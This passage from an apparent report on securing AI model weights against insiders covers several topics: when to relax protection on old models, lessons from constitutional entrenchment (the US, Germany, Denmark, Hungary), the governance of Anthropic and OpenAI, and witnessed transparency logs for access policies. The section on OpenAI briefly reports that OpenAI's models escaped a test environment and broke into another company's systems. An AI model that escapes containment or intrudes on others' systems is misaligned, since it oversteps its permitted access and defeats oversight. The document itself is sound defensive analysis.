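Both defences depend on software that someone maintains. Lee and Lee propose keeping labels in a central registry, where changes would get stricter review than ordinary ones, and listing every agreement that refers to a relabelled field so that people can recheck those agreements. They have not built this registry. At an AI developer, anyone who could single-handedly edit the registry, the list of checksums or the export program would count as someone who can reach the weights.

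### Downgrading old models

A developer that never lowered a label would protect every old model as strictly as its newest. If it added four frontier models a year, it would have 20 under the two-person rule after five years. Custodians would spend much of their time approving reads of models that no longer mattered, which would encourage them to approve requests by habit.

The danger of a theft can also fall over time even though the weights don't change. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing an old one. A commentator on rud.is argues that this is already true of Mythos 5 because equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 are freely available. A developer should lower a model's label only after comparing it with those models on the abilities that led to the restriction.

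A model's age alone is a poor test of whether it still needs protection. Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies many historical records after 25 years, with exceptions for subjects such as weapons of mass destruction. An automatic rule for models would remove protection without anyone checking whether it was still needed. A two-year-old model may still be among the most capable at one dangerous task, and better tools may let it do more than it could in its original tests. Age is better used to decide when a model is due for review.

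Lowering a model's label loosens access to it, so the fictional developer should require the same approvals and seven-day wait as for an edit to the rule itself. The notice to reviewers should read "150 more people will be able to read these weights alone", not "label correction". The team that wants easier access can supply the test results but should not choose the tests or approve the change.

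The developer can also downgrade in stages. It might first let more researchers use the old model through a monitored service, where it could withdraw access if the tests turned out to be wrong. Letting them copy the weights should come last, because the developer can't undo it. If nobody uses the model any more, the developer can keep the label and move the encrypted weights to offline storage, which avoids most of the daily cost.

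## What do constitutions teach about rules for changing rules?

If the fictional developer required an outsider to approve any loosening of the rule on its strongest model, as suggested earlier, two administrators who can edit that requirement could remove the outsider. Constitutions have the same weakness, because a clause that protects elections or rights is only as safe as the rule for amending it. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment, and constitutional lawyers have long studied when it works.

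### How constitutions entrench their rules

**Supermajorities.** Most constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment, so the governing party usually needs some of its opponents' votes. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) must ratify it. A party that wins the required supermajorities by itself can amend the constitution without its opponents' votes.

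Article V also has separate bodies propose and ratify amendments. Congress can't ratify its own proposals, and state legislators don't owe their jobs to Congress. If two-thirds of the state legislatures ask for one, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments. The states have never used this route, but George Mason argued for something like it in 1787 because Congress itself might need restraining. At the fictional developer, nobody but the owners can start a change that limits the owners.

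Under section 88 of Denmark's constitution, parliament passes an amendment, an election follows, and the new parliament must pass the same text. Voters must then approve it in a referendum, by a majority that includes at least 40% of the electorate. The activation delay described earlier gives other people time to object but leaves the same approvers in place, whereas Denmark's delay lets voters replace the legislators who approved the amendment. A developer could copy this by rotating its outside approvers and requiring the new ones to confirm the most serious changes.

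**Unamendable clauses.** Amending Germany's Basic Law normally takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. But under Article 79(3), no majority may abolish the division into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

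Article 79(1) of Germany's Basic Law requires every amendment to change the constitution's text expressly. Its drafters had seen parliaments pass laws that contradicted the previous constitution without altering its text, as long as two-thirds agreed. They had also seen the Reichstag pass the Enabling Act by the required two-thirds in March 1933, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. That act let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Requiring express changes would be a good rule for access policies too, since an exception in another file can defeat a restriction whose own wording never changes.

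Germany's Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment violates Article 79(3), and it has read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without later notice or ordinary court review, over the dissent of three of the eight judges.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law doesn't list itself among the things that nobody may amend. On a literal reading, parliament could repeal it by a two-thirds vote one day and abolish the states the next. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this reading because it would make the clause pointless. A policy engine can't interpret a rule by its purpose, as judges can. If a file forbids edits to the rule on model weights and the prohibition doesn't cover itself, the software will let an administrator delete the prohibition.

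### Can an amendment rule change itself?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that there was a logical problem even when an amendment rule does cover itself. He set it out in the journal *Mind* in 1969, according to Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. The constitution contains an amendment clause, AC.1: an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K.1, such as ratification by three-quarters of the states.
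2. Someone proposes a new clause, AC.2: an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K.2, such as ratification by two-thirds of the states.
3. The proposal meets K.1, so by AC.1 it is valid.
4. An amendment that two-thirds of the states ratify, but not three-quarters, is now valid under AC.2 and invalid under AC.1.

Countries do use their amendment rules to change those same rules, even though this means deriving a conclusion that contradicts its premise, which no sound argument can do. Denmark's earlier constitution required 45% of the electorate to support a change. A reform failed in 1939 with about 44.5%. In 1953, just under 46% backed a new constitution, which also lowered the requirement to 40%.

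One way to avoid the paradox is to say that an amendment clause can't govern its own amendment, so a higher rule must. But that rule then needs a rule above it, and so on without end. Sandhu and colleagues met the same problem when they considered adding more and more levels of administrative roles. The main answers to the paradox stop this regress in different ways, and each has a counterpart for an approval threshold stored in the system it protects.

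Ross answered that an unwritten rule stands behind the written amendment clause: obey the authority that the constitution names until that authority names a successor. Peter Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* calls this rule an "invisible, immutable amendment clause". Because it never changes, nothing has to amend itself. The software counterpart is the program that reads and enforces the threshold. Amazon's approval teams control their own thresholds, as described earlier, because Amazon's code requires it, and a customer's administrator can't edit that code. If a developer writes its own policy engine, its engineers can edit the equivalent code, so that code needs as much protection as the threshold.

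H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued that the old and new procedures don't conflict because they apply at different times. The old one (AC.1) governs until someone uses it to install the new one (AC.2), which governs afterwards. Software works the same way. If a file requires three approvals for any edit to itself, the policy engine checks for three approvals before it writes a new number. Three people can therefore lower the threshold to one, after which a single person can change anything in the file.

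Suber argues that the paradox arises only if legal change has to be a logical deduction. Building on Hart's general theory of law, he holds that an amendment is valid because officials and the public accept it as law. For a developer, this means that a threshold stored in a file binds only while the people who run the machines treat that file as the policy. If the chief executive orders engineers to copy the weights to a new cluster with a new policy, and they obey, the old threshold remains intact but does not protect the copy. Splitting the decryption key among custodians, as described earlier, makes such an order harder to carry out, but this safeguard still depends on custodians who are willing to refuse.

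### Hungary's four-fifths rule

The weakest-route principle also applies to entrenchment, which does little good if it is easy to remove. Suppose *t*(*r*) is the number of approvals needed to change rule *r*, and *g*(*r*) is the rule that sets this number. If the same people can approve changes at every level, the number that protects *r* in practice is

*e*(*r*) = min { *t*(*r*), *t*(*g*(*r*)), *t*(*g*(*g*(*r*))), … },

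where the list ends at a rule that governs its own amendment. A rule that needs five approvals is worth only two if two people can edit the number five.

Hungary's old constitution dated from 1949, but parliament transformed it during the change of regime in 1989 and 1990. Its preamble described the text as valid "until the country's new Constitution is adopted", and a two-thirds vote of the single-chamber parliament could amend it. In 1995 the governing coalition, which held more than two-thirds of the seats, added a clause to reassure the opposition that it would not write the new constitution alone. The clause required four-fifths of members to approve the detailed rules for preparing the new text, but a two-thirds vote could still adopt the constitution itself or delete the clause.

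The 2010 election gave the right-wing governing party a two-thirds majority, as Chronowski, Bárd and Sulyok recount in their study of the Hungarian constitution. Fidesz and its Christian Democrat ally had 263 of the 386 seats, more than the 258 needed to amend the constitution but fewer than the 309 needed to satisfy the four-fifths clause. The two parties deleted the clause that year by an ordinary amendment and prepared a new constitution without the opposition's agreement. D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011) reported that parliament approved it in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, with one abstention. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted both the drafting and the vote.

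The four-fifths clause lacked self-entrenchment, which Suber's book chapter *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* defines as protection of a text by words within that text. One more sentence, requiring four-fifths to change the clause itself, would have closed this route. It is impossible to know whether a party that wanted a new constitution so much would then have found another way.

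A rule that restricts changes to other rules can last even if it doesn't protect itself. New Zealand's electoral law requires 75% of members of parliament, or a referendum, to change a few provisions such as the voting age. The section that imposes this requirement isn't on its own list, so a simple majority could repeal it. No government has done so since New Zealand first adopted this arrangement in 1956. Politicians there expect to lose power one day and would not want their opponents to follow the example, but that concern wouldn't restrain a thief with a stolen administrator account.

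Delaware's corporate law closes the gap automatically. If a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, requires a larger vote than the law does, section 242 allows changes to that requirement only by the same larger vote. The fictional developer could build the same rule into its policy engine, which would refuse any change to an approval threshold unless the change had at least as many approvals as the current threshold requires. An administrator could then no longer get around a threshold by lowering it first.

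### The constitutions of AI companies

AI companies have governing documents of their own, which determine who chooses the directors and who can change that arrangement.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public purpose, and the trustees have no financial stake in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. As a "failsafe", a supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow over time. As of June 2024, one route needed 85% of the voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

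The company has since changed these documents. On 7 October 2026, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the certificate offered no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of stockholders. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained some mechanism for dissolving the trust. If so, outsiders could read the certificate but not the rule for dissolving the trust.

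Anthropic's stock-market filing later that month added another centre of power. Under the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and employees hold shares with votes on a few limited ones. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that the founders' share was not in the first draft of the filing and has no expiry date. The share disappears once most of the founders have left, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Anthropic completed its listing in November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

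Under Delaware's usual rule, the board proposes a change to the certificate and the stockholders approve it. For ordinary amendments, Anthropic therefore resembles Article V, since the trust chooses most of the board and the founders dominate the stockholder vote. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the company's leaders and staff, the people an outside body would most need to restrain, can remove the restraint by agreeing with one another. Unlike two owners changing a setting, they would have to do it openly and in large numbers.

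OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) lists actions that appear to need the consent of the Foundation's special class of shares. One is creating new shares that can vote on directors, which would otherwise be an easy way to dilute the Foundation's control. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, which gives the office a chance to object but not a veto.

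The same conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the operating company's board, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee. That implies a large overlap between the two boards. A second approval adds little if the same people give it, as with Arbitrum's two groups of the same 12 people.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest | The Foundation appoints every director |
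| Who can change this | In 2023, trustees with stockholders or directors, or a stockholder supermajority alone; in 2026, founders with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | The Foundation's consent appears necessary for changes that would weaken its control |
| Outside check on amendments | Public filings as a listed company | Advance notice to Delaware's attorney general |
| Closest point to access rules | Trust receives advance notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model | Safety and Security Committee can halt releases |

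Neither arrangement seems to cover the rules on who may read the weights or edit permissions. The notice that loops describes probably covers deals in which Anthropic hands a model to someone else. An administrator who joined the custodian group would transfer nothing until he or she copied the weights, and would not send a notice then. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust also has no authority over day-to-day management. It could act on poor access controls only by advising the company or choosing different directors.

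At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain understands as an effective right to approve the company's actions, including releases. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) called this the most significant test of the arrangement so far and questioned how well the committee's power had worked. A power to stop releases is of limited use against a model that does harm before its release, or against an insider who copies one.

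### How far the comparison holds

A constitution has defenders outside the government it restrains. Judges can strike down unlawful acts, newspapers report proposed amendments, and opposition parties have good reason to read those amendments closely. An access policy has few such defenders. Nobody can ask a judge to annul an edit to the custodian group merely because it broke an internal rule, the public never sees the edit, and the reviewers and administrators usually answer to the same chief executive.

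Hungary also shows the limits of those defenders. The governing majority repealed the four-fifths clause in public, over the opposition's objections. In November 2010, weeks after the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax, the same majority removed most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. A court can defend a constitution only if the amendment rule also protects the court. The equivalent at an AI developer is a rule that stops administrators from changing who audits them.

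In some respects, a company can enforce rules about changing rules more easily than a country can. Software counts approvals exactly and blocks a change that has too few, whereas a constitution depends on officials to obey it. Unlike a sovereign country, a developer is also subject to the law of the land, so it could put its most important access rule into a contract or a regulator's conditions. Changing the rule in the software would then put the company in breach, and an outsider would have the right to complain, though they would first have to learn of the change. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already takes roughly this form for its corporate structure.

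### The case against entrenchment

Entrenchment protects mistakes as firmly as good rules, and it favours whoever writes the rules first. Article V of the US Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. It still forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Any 13 states can block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population.

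According to Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the legal scholar Linder argued that courts should prevent the entrenchment of an amendment clause because it would create immutable rules, which are undemocratic. Suber replies that an entrenched clause doesn't necessarily entrench itself, and that even a self-entrenched clause isn't necessarily immutable. A clause that takes a four-fifths majority to repeal can still be repealed. But that majority may be out of reach for decades, so the practical worry remains.

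Hungary's new constitution requires a two-thirds vote to change laws on many subjects, including the pension system. The party that had removed a four-fifths requirement left its successors with a two-thirds one. The parties that boycotted the vote on the constitution had called the project an attempt to entrench the government's power. An owner at the fictional developer could similarly write a rule that nobody may remove an owner without that owner's consent, then entrench it in the name of security.

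Honest mistakes are more likely. Suppose the developer entrenches a rule that protects everything in the `atlas` folder and later moves the weights to a new storage system. The rule now protects an empty folder, and correcting it requires approval from outsiders who may be slow to respond.

The stockholders' failsafe in Anthropic's 2023 design partly addressed this. The required supermajority grew over time, so the arrangement was easiest to change while it was new, when its faults were most likely to appear. This suits corporate governance better than access rules, since a thief can strike in the first month as easily as in the fifth year. The asymmetric approval described earlier works better for access rules. Extending the rule to the new storage system only tightens access, so two administrators could approve it the same day.

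An entrenched rule that turns out to be too strict would still be slow to fix. The developer can limit this problem by entrenching only the requirement for two custodians, the list of people who may edit that requirement, and the threshold for changing either. Folder names, time limits and the details of each research project can stay in ordinary rules, which two administrators can correct in an afternoon.

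## How can outsiders check that no change to the rules was hidden?

Suppose the fictional developer has entrenched its two-custodian rule, and an auditor visits to check that nobody has loosened it. In March an identity administrator lowered the approval threshold to one, copied the weights, restored the threshold an hour later and deleted both changes from the audit log. The auditor finds the correct rule in place and no record of the changes. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who had saved a small piece of earlier evidence could detect the deletion.

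### Why an ordinary audit log fails

Most audit logs are kept in an ordinary database. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that insiders as well as outside attackers can tamper with such a database, so its readers have to trust whoever runs it.

The developer could give the log to a separate team or keep it in storage that blocks deletions. Either would stop a lone administrator from hiding a change. But these measures give little assurance to an outsider who suspects the company's leaders, since the leaders may be able to instruct both teams. Records can also go missing for innocent reasons. Ruby Central's key logs were no longer available when it investigated Arko's access, and outsiders often can't tell whether a missing record expired or somebody deleted it. The six-monthly audits in the EU's code of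 practice have the same problem if the developer supplies the history.

### Eight policy versions in one hash

A cryptographic hash is a checksum so strong that nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. A common type is 32 bytes long, however large the file is. If an auditor records the hash of a policy file, the developer can't later swap in a different file without the auditor noticing.

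A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the version that web security uses:

- The hash of a single entry *v* is HASH(0x00 ‖ *v*).
- The hash of a pair is HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where left and right are the two hashes below it.

The sign ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. With eight policy versions, the tree looks like this:

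```
                   R8
           /                \
        h1-4                h5-8
       /    \              /    \
    h1-2    h3-4        h5-6    h7-8
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of version 1, h1-2 is the hash of the pair h1 and h2, and so on. The top hash, R8, depends on every version. The developer signs R8 together with the number of versions, and this signed statement is a checkpoint.

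Suppose version 5 is the one that lowered the threshold, and version 6 restored it. An inclusion proof shows that a version is in the log. An auditor who has the file for version 5 and the checkpoint needs three more hashes from the developer, h6, h7-8 and h1-4:

1. Hash the file to get h5.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get h5-6.
3. Combine h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8.
4. Combine h1-4 with h5-8, and compare the result with R8.

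Doubling the number of versions adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of a million versions needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the checkpoint after version 6 and returns after version 8. The top hash of the six-version tree, R6, combines h1-4 and h5-6. The developer supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The auditor checks that the first two combine to give R6, then uses all three to check R8. If the administrator had replaced versions 5 and 6 with harmless files, h5-6 would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both R6 and the new R8.

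This works only because the auditor had already saved R6. If the administrator rewrote the log before any checkpoint left the company, the new log would look normal.

### Two histories at once

The owner of a log can also keep a second, different one. The fictional developer could give its enforcing software a log with all eight versions and give auditors another without versions 5 and 6. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log owner can use this "split view" to get around their checks.

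The auditors could detect a split view by comparing checkpoints with everyone else, but it is easier to have independent witnesses make the comparison. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log. When the log's owner submits a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is correct. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the countersignature to mean that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent state of the log that the witness had seen. Without the time, an owner could hide recent changes by showing auditors an old checkpoint.

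Witnesses may be offline, so most systems require countersignatures from only some of them. If *k* of *n* witnesses must sign, any two groups of *k* share at least 2*k* − *n* members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so the owner needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get both signed.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
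|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Under the three-of-ten rule in the last row, the owner can show one history to three honest witnesses and another to three others. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda warns that the people checking the log must then see signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses.

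Valsorda built a small public directory of encryption keys with a log and three witnesses, two of which must sign. With that threshold, the log needs only one colluding witness to show different people different histories, although Valsorda writes that it would need a quorum. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, his own organisation, which also runs the directory. Geomys could in principle show each of the other two witnesses a different history and countersign both, and nobody would notice without comparing the two outsiders' records. The directory is a demonstration, and there is no sign of misuse. An AI developer should not count its own witness towards the required signatures.

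### Certificates that nobody had asked for

The oldest large system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and any authority that a browser trusts can issue one for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Under Certificate Transparency, a response to the attack, authorities record certificates in public logs. Many browsers reject certificates that lack proof that at least two logs have accepted them. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

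In September 2025 this revealed that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address where the internet company Cloudflare runs a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

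The first certificate dated from February 2024, so the evidence had been public for 18 months. Cloudflare operates logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But its alerts did not work for numerical addresses, and it had so many certificates that it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. Other people noticed first, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports to its vulnerability programme before acting on a third, sent to a public mailing list.

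Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Most programs that use its lookup service accept certificates that are not in any log, so Fina could have left these out of the logs. A log is much more useful if software refuses anything missing from it.

### Software releases and Apple's servers

Software developers use similar logs to record releases. Google's log for the Go programming language holds a hash of every package version, and Go's download tool checks an inclusion proof for each package it fetches. Rekor, a log run by the Sigstore project, records signatures on software in several languages.

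Rekor helped investigators in December 2024, when an attacker published four malicious versions of a Python package called Ultralytics. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), by the Python package site PyPI, explains that the log showed the first versions had come through the project's own automated release process, so investigators knew to look for malicious code in the source files or the build. The later versions had no signed record of their origin because the attacker had used an old access token that nobody had cancelled. An access-policy log could help in the same way, since a live rule with no matching entry would show that somebody had bypassed the normal process.

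The nearest precedent at a company that runs AI models is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a service for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a publicly logged software release can read it, according to Apple's announcement as published on ComputerBase. Apple cannot remove a release from the log without being detected. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases, check the log's consistency and download the software.

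The check happens on the customer's device, which an administrator at Apple's data centre cannot reach. xAI, by contrast, publishes Grok's prompts without proof that Grok is using them.

### A log for access policy

The fictional developer can publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each version of its access policy and show the contents only to a few auditors. It can't publish the policy itself, as Apple publishes software, because the policy names the 12 custodians, whom a thief could then target.

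An ordinary hash could reveal what a policy file says, because the files are short and predictable. An outsider could guess the text "approvals_required: 1", hash it and check for a match. Valsorda solved this problem for email addresses with a special hash that only the directory can compute. The developer can instead add 32 random bytes to each file before hashing it, because nobody needs to look up a policy version by its contents, as Valsorda's users do with addresses. Auditors receive the random bytes with the file.

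| Party | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Fingerprints and countersigned checkpoints | Can check that nobody has rewritten the history |
| Witnesses | Checkpoints and consistency proofs | Countersign each consistent checkpoint |
| Auditors | Every policy version and its random bytes | Check the fingerprints and read the changes |
| Enforcing software | The new version, its inclusion proof and the countersignatures | Applies the version only if everything matches |

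When administrators have approved a change, the build server sends the file to the auditors and then adds its fingerprint to the log. The order matters because, as Valsorda notes, losing an original file looks the same as refusing to show it. The witnesses then countersign the new checkpoint. Before it applies the version, the enforcing software checks three things:

- The file's hash leads, through the inclusion proof, to a checkpoint that four of five witnesses have countersigned.
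- If the change loosens a rule, at least seven days have passed since the witnesses signed. An administrator can't shorten the activation delay by backdating an approval, because the witnesses supply the date.
- The version is later in the log than the one now in force. An inclusion proof shows only that a version is somewhere in the log, so without this check an administrator could load a looser rule from two years ago. Restoring an old version means logging it again.

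Tightening changes still take effect at once, so the software should log them afterwards.

Adding 24 custodians or relabelling `atlas` doesn't change the rule's text, so each entry's fingerprint should cover the rule, group memberships, labels, and the lists of administrators and required reviewers. It should also cover the witnesses' public keys, because anyone who can change those keys in the enforcing software could replace the witnesses with their own accounts. The developer should publish the list of keys so that outsiders can see any replacement.

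Several existing projects use parts of this design, though none was made for access policies. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a logging system whose verifiers reject any signature that the signer has not publicly logged. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (IETF, 2026), a draft web standard, makes the inclusion proof and other parties' countersignatures part of the certificate, so an unlogged certificate would be invalid. *CLL* (IETF, 2026), another draft, covers logs that typically hold only hashes of the operator's records, with an outside witness checking each checkpoint.

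### Who could serve as a witness?

A witness needs a reliable server and independence from the developer. It doesn't need to understand access control or see any secrets, because it handles only hashes. A university, a government AI institute, a non-profit evaluator or a rival AI developer could therefore do the job, and the rival would have a motive to report a conflict. A supplier that depends on the developer for much of its income would be a poor choice. Choosing five witnesses in one country would also be a poor choice, because the government there might order them all to cooperate.

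Public witnesses already exist, but in 2026 they were still mostly experimental. The Witness Network keeps a list of logs that participating witnesses agree to check. Valsorda got his directory onto the list by submitting a few lines of text, and witnessing added less than a second to each new checkpoint. As of April 2026, a team at Google was running development and staging witnesses and still preparing a production one, according to Transparency.dev. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the small network operator had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second and was still building its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness is likely to have bugs and that no one is paged when it fails.

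An AI developer could test its design with these services now. For its real policy, it would probably need contracts with witnesses that promise to stay online. If two of the five witnesses were down, no change that loosens the rules could enter the log, but a change that already has to wait seven days can usually wait a few more hours.

Auditors are harder to find because they see who can approve reads and must understand what a change does. The outside approver for the strongest model already has this knowledge but shouldn't check their own decisions, and neither should an internal auditor who approves changes.

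### What a valid log can hide

An accurate log can record a harmful decision. In May 2026 an attacker took over the legitimate release process of a software project called TanStack and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. VentureBeat reports that every version carried a valid signed record of its origin. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity's explanation that such records confirm which process produced a package, but not whether the process was behaving as intended. Similarly, if two identity administrators at the fictional developer approved a harmful edit, the log would accurately record their approval.

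The log also can't prove that the logged policy is the one in force, because the live system can drift from it. The developer can't add a countersignature check to a cloud provider's policy engine, but it could add one to software it runs itself, such as the service that hands out decryption keys for the weights. The engineers who maintain that service could then remove the check. Apple's approach would help here too. The key service could run only software whose fingerprint is in the log, on hardware that measures the software as it starts, and the witnesses or auditors could ask for that measurement.

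Publishing changes in a log doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. Trail of Bits warns that an unmonitored log loses much of its value, as Cloudflare's 18 months of missed certificates show. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that the log is behaving correctly from checking that its entries are safe, and observes that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. Witnesses do not read the entries. Those who do need to know which ones are unusual. Cloudflare has since stopped emailing customers about certificates it issued for them itself, so that the remaining alerts are worth checking. The developer could similarly have its build server mark each change that loosens the rules for the auditors, who should spot-check the unmarked changes in case the marking is wrong.

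A log would have revealed the administrator's one-hour change in March, but only after the weights were stolen. To prevent the theft, the developer still needs the activation delay, which the enforcing software checks against the witnesses' dates.

### Secrecy and cost

Even if the log shows only random-looking fingerprints, outsiders can see when the policy changes. A competitor or intruder who saw a burst of entries on a Sunday night could infer that the developer had discovered a break-in. The developer can hide the timing by adding an entry every hour whether or not anything has changed, using hashes of random data as filler. Auditors would also receive the filler data, so they could check that no real version was disguised as filler. At 24 entries a day, the log would take more than a century to reach a million.

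The auditors' copies are a more serious risk, because together they form a history of everyone who has had power over the weights. The auditors could read them at the developer's offices and take away only the hashes, provided they compute these on their own devices. The developer could also delay disclosing the most sensitive details. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it. That delay would be acceptable for checking past changes, but too long for anyone to veto a change that takes effect after seven days.

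A policy log would need negligible computing power. Valsorda added the log, the privacy protections and the witnesses to his directory in fewer than 500 lines of code, on top of existing free software. IPng's *Introducing Static CT Log* (2025) describes starting a production certificate log on one virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a policy log would be far smaller.

People's time costs more. If the fictional developer made 300 policy changes a year, 20 of which loosened the rules, an auditor who spent two hours on each of those 20 and five minutes on each of the others would need about 63 hours a year. Engineers would also have to maintain the log, and a fault in it could look like tampering. Certificate logs have failed often enough that Andrew Ayer, a veteran monitor, spoke about the patterns at a 2025 conference, according to Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025).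 The developer should agree with its witnesses in advance on how to replace a broken log. For instance, the last countersigned checkpoint of the old log could become the first entry in the new one. Otherwise an administrator who wanted to erase the history could break the log on purpose and start again.
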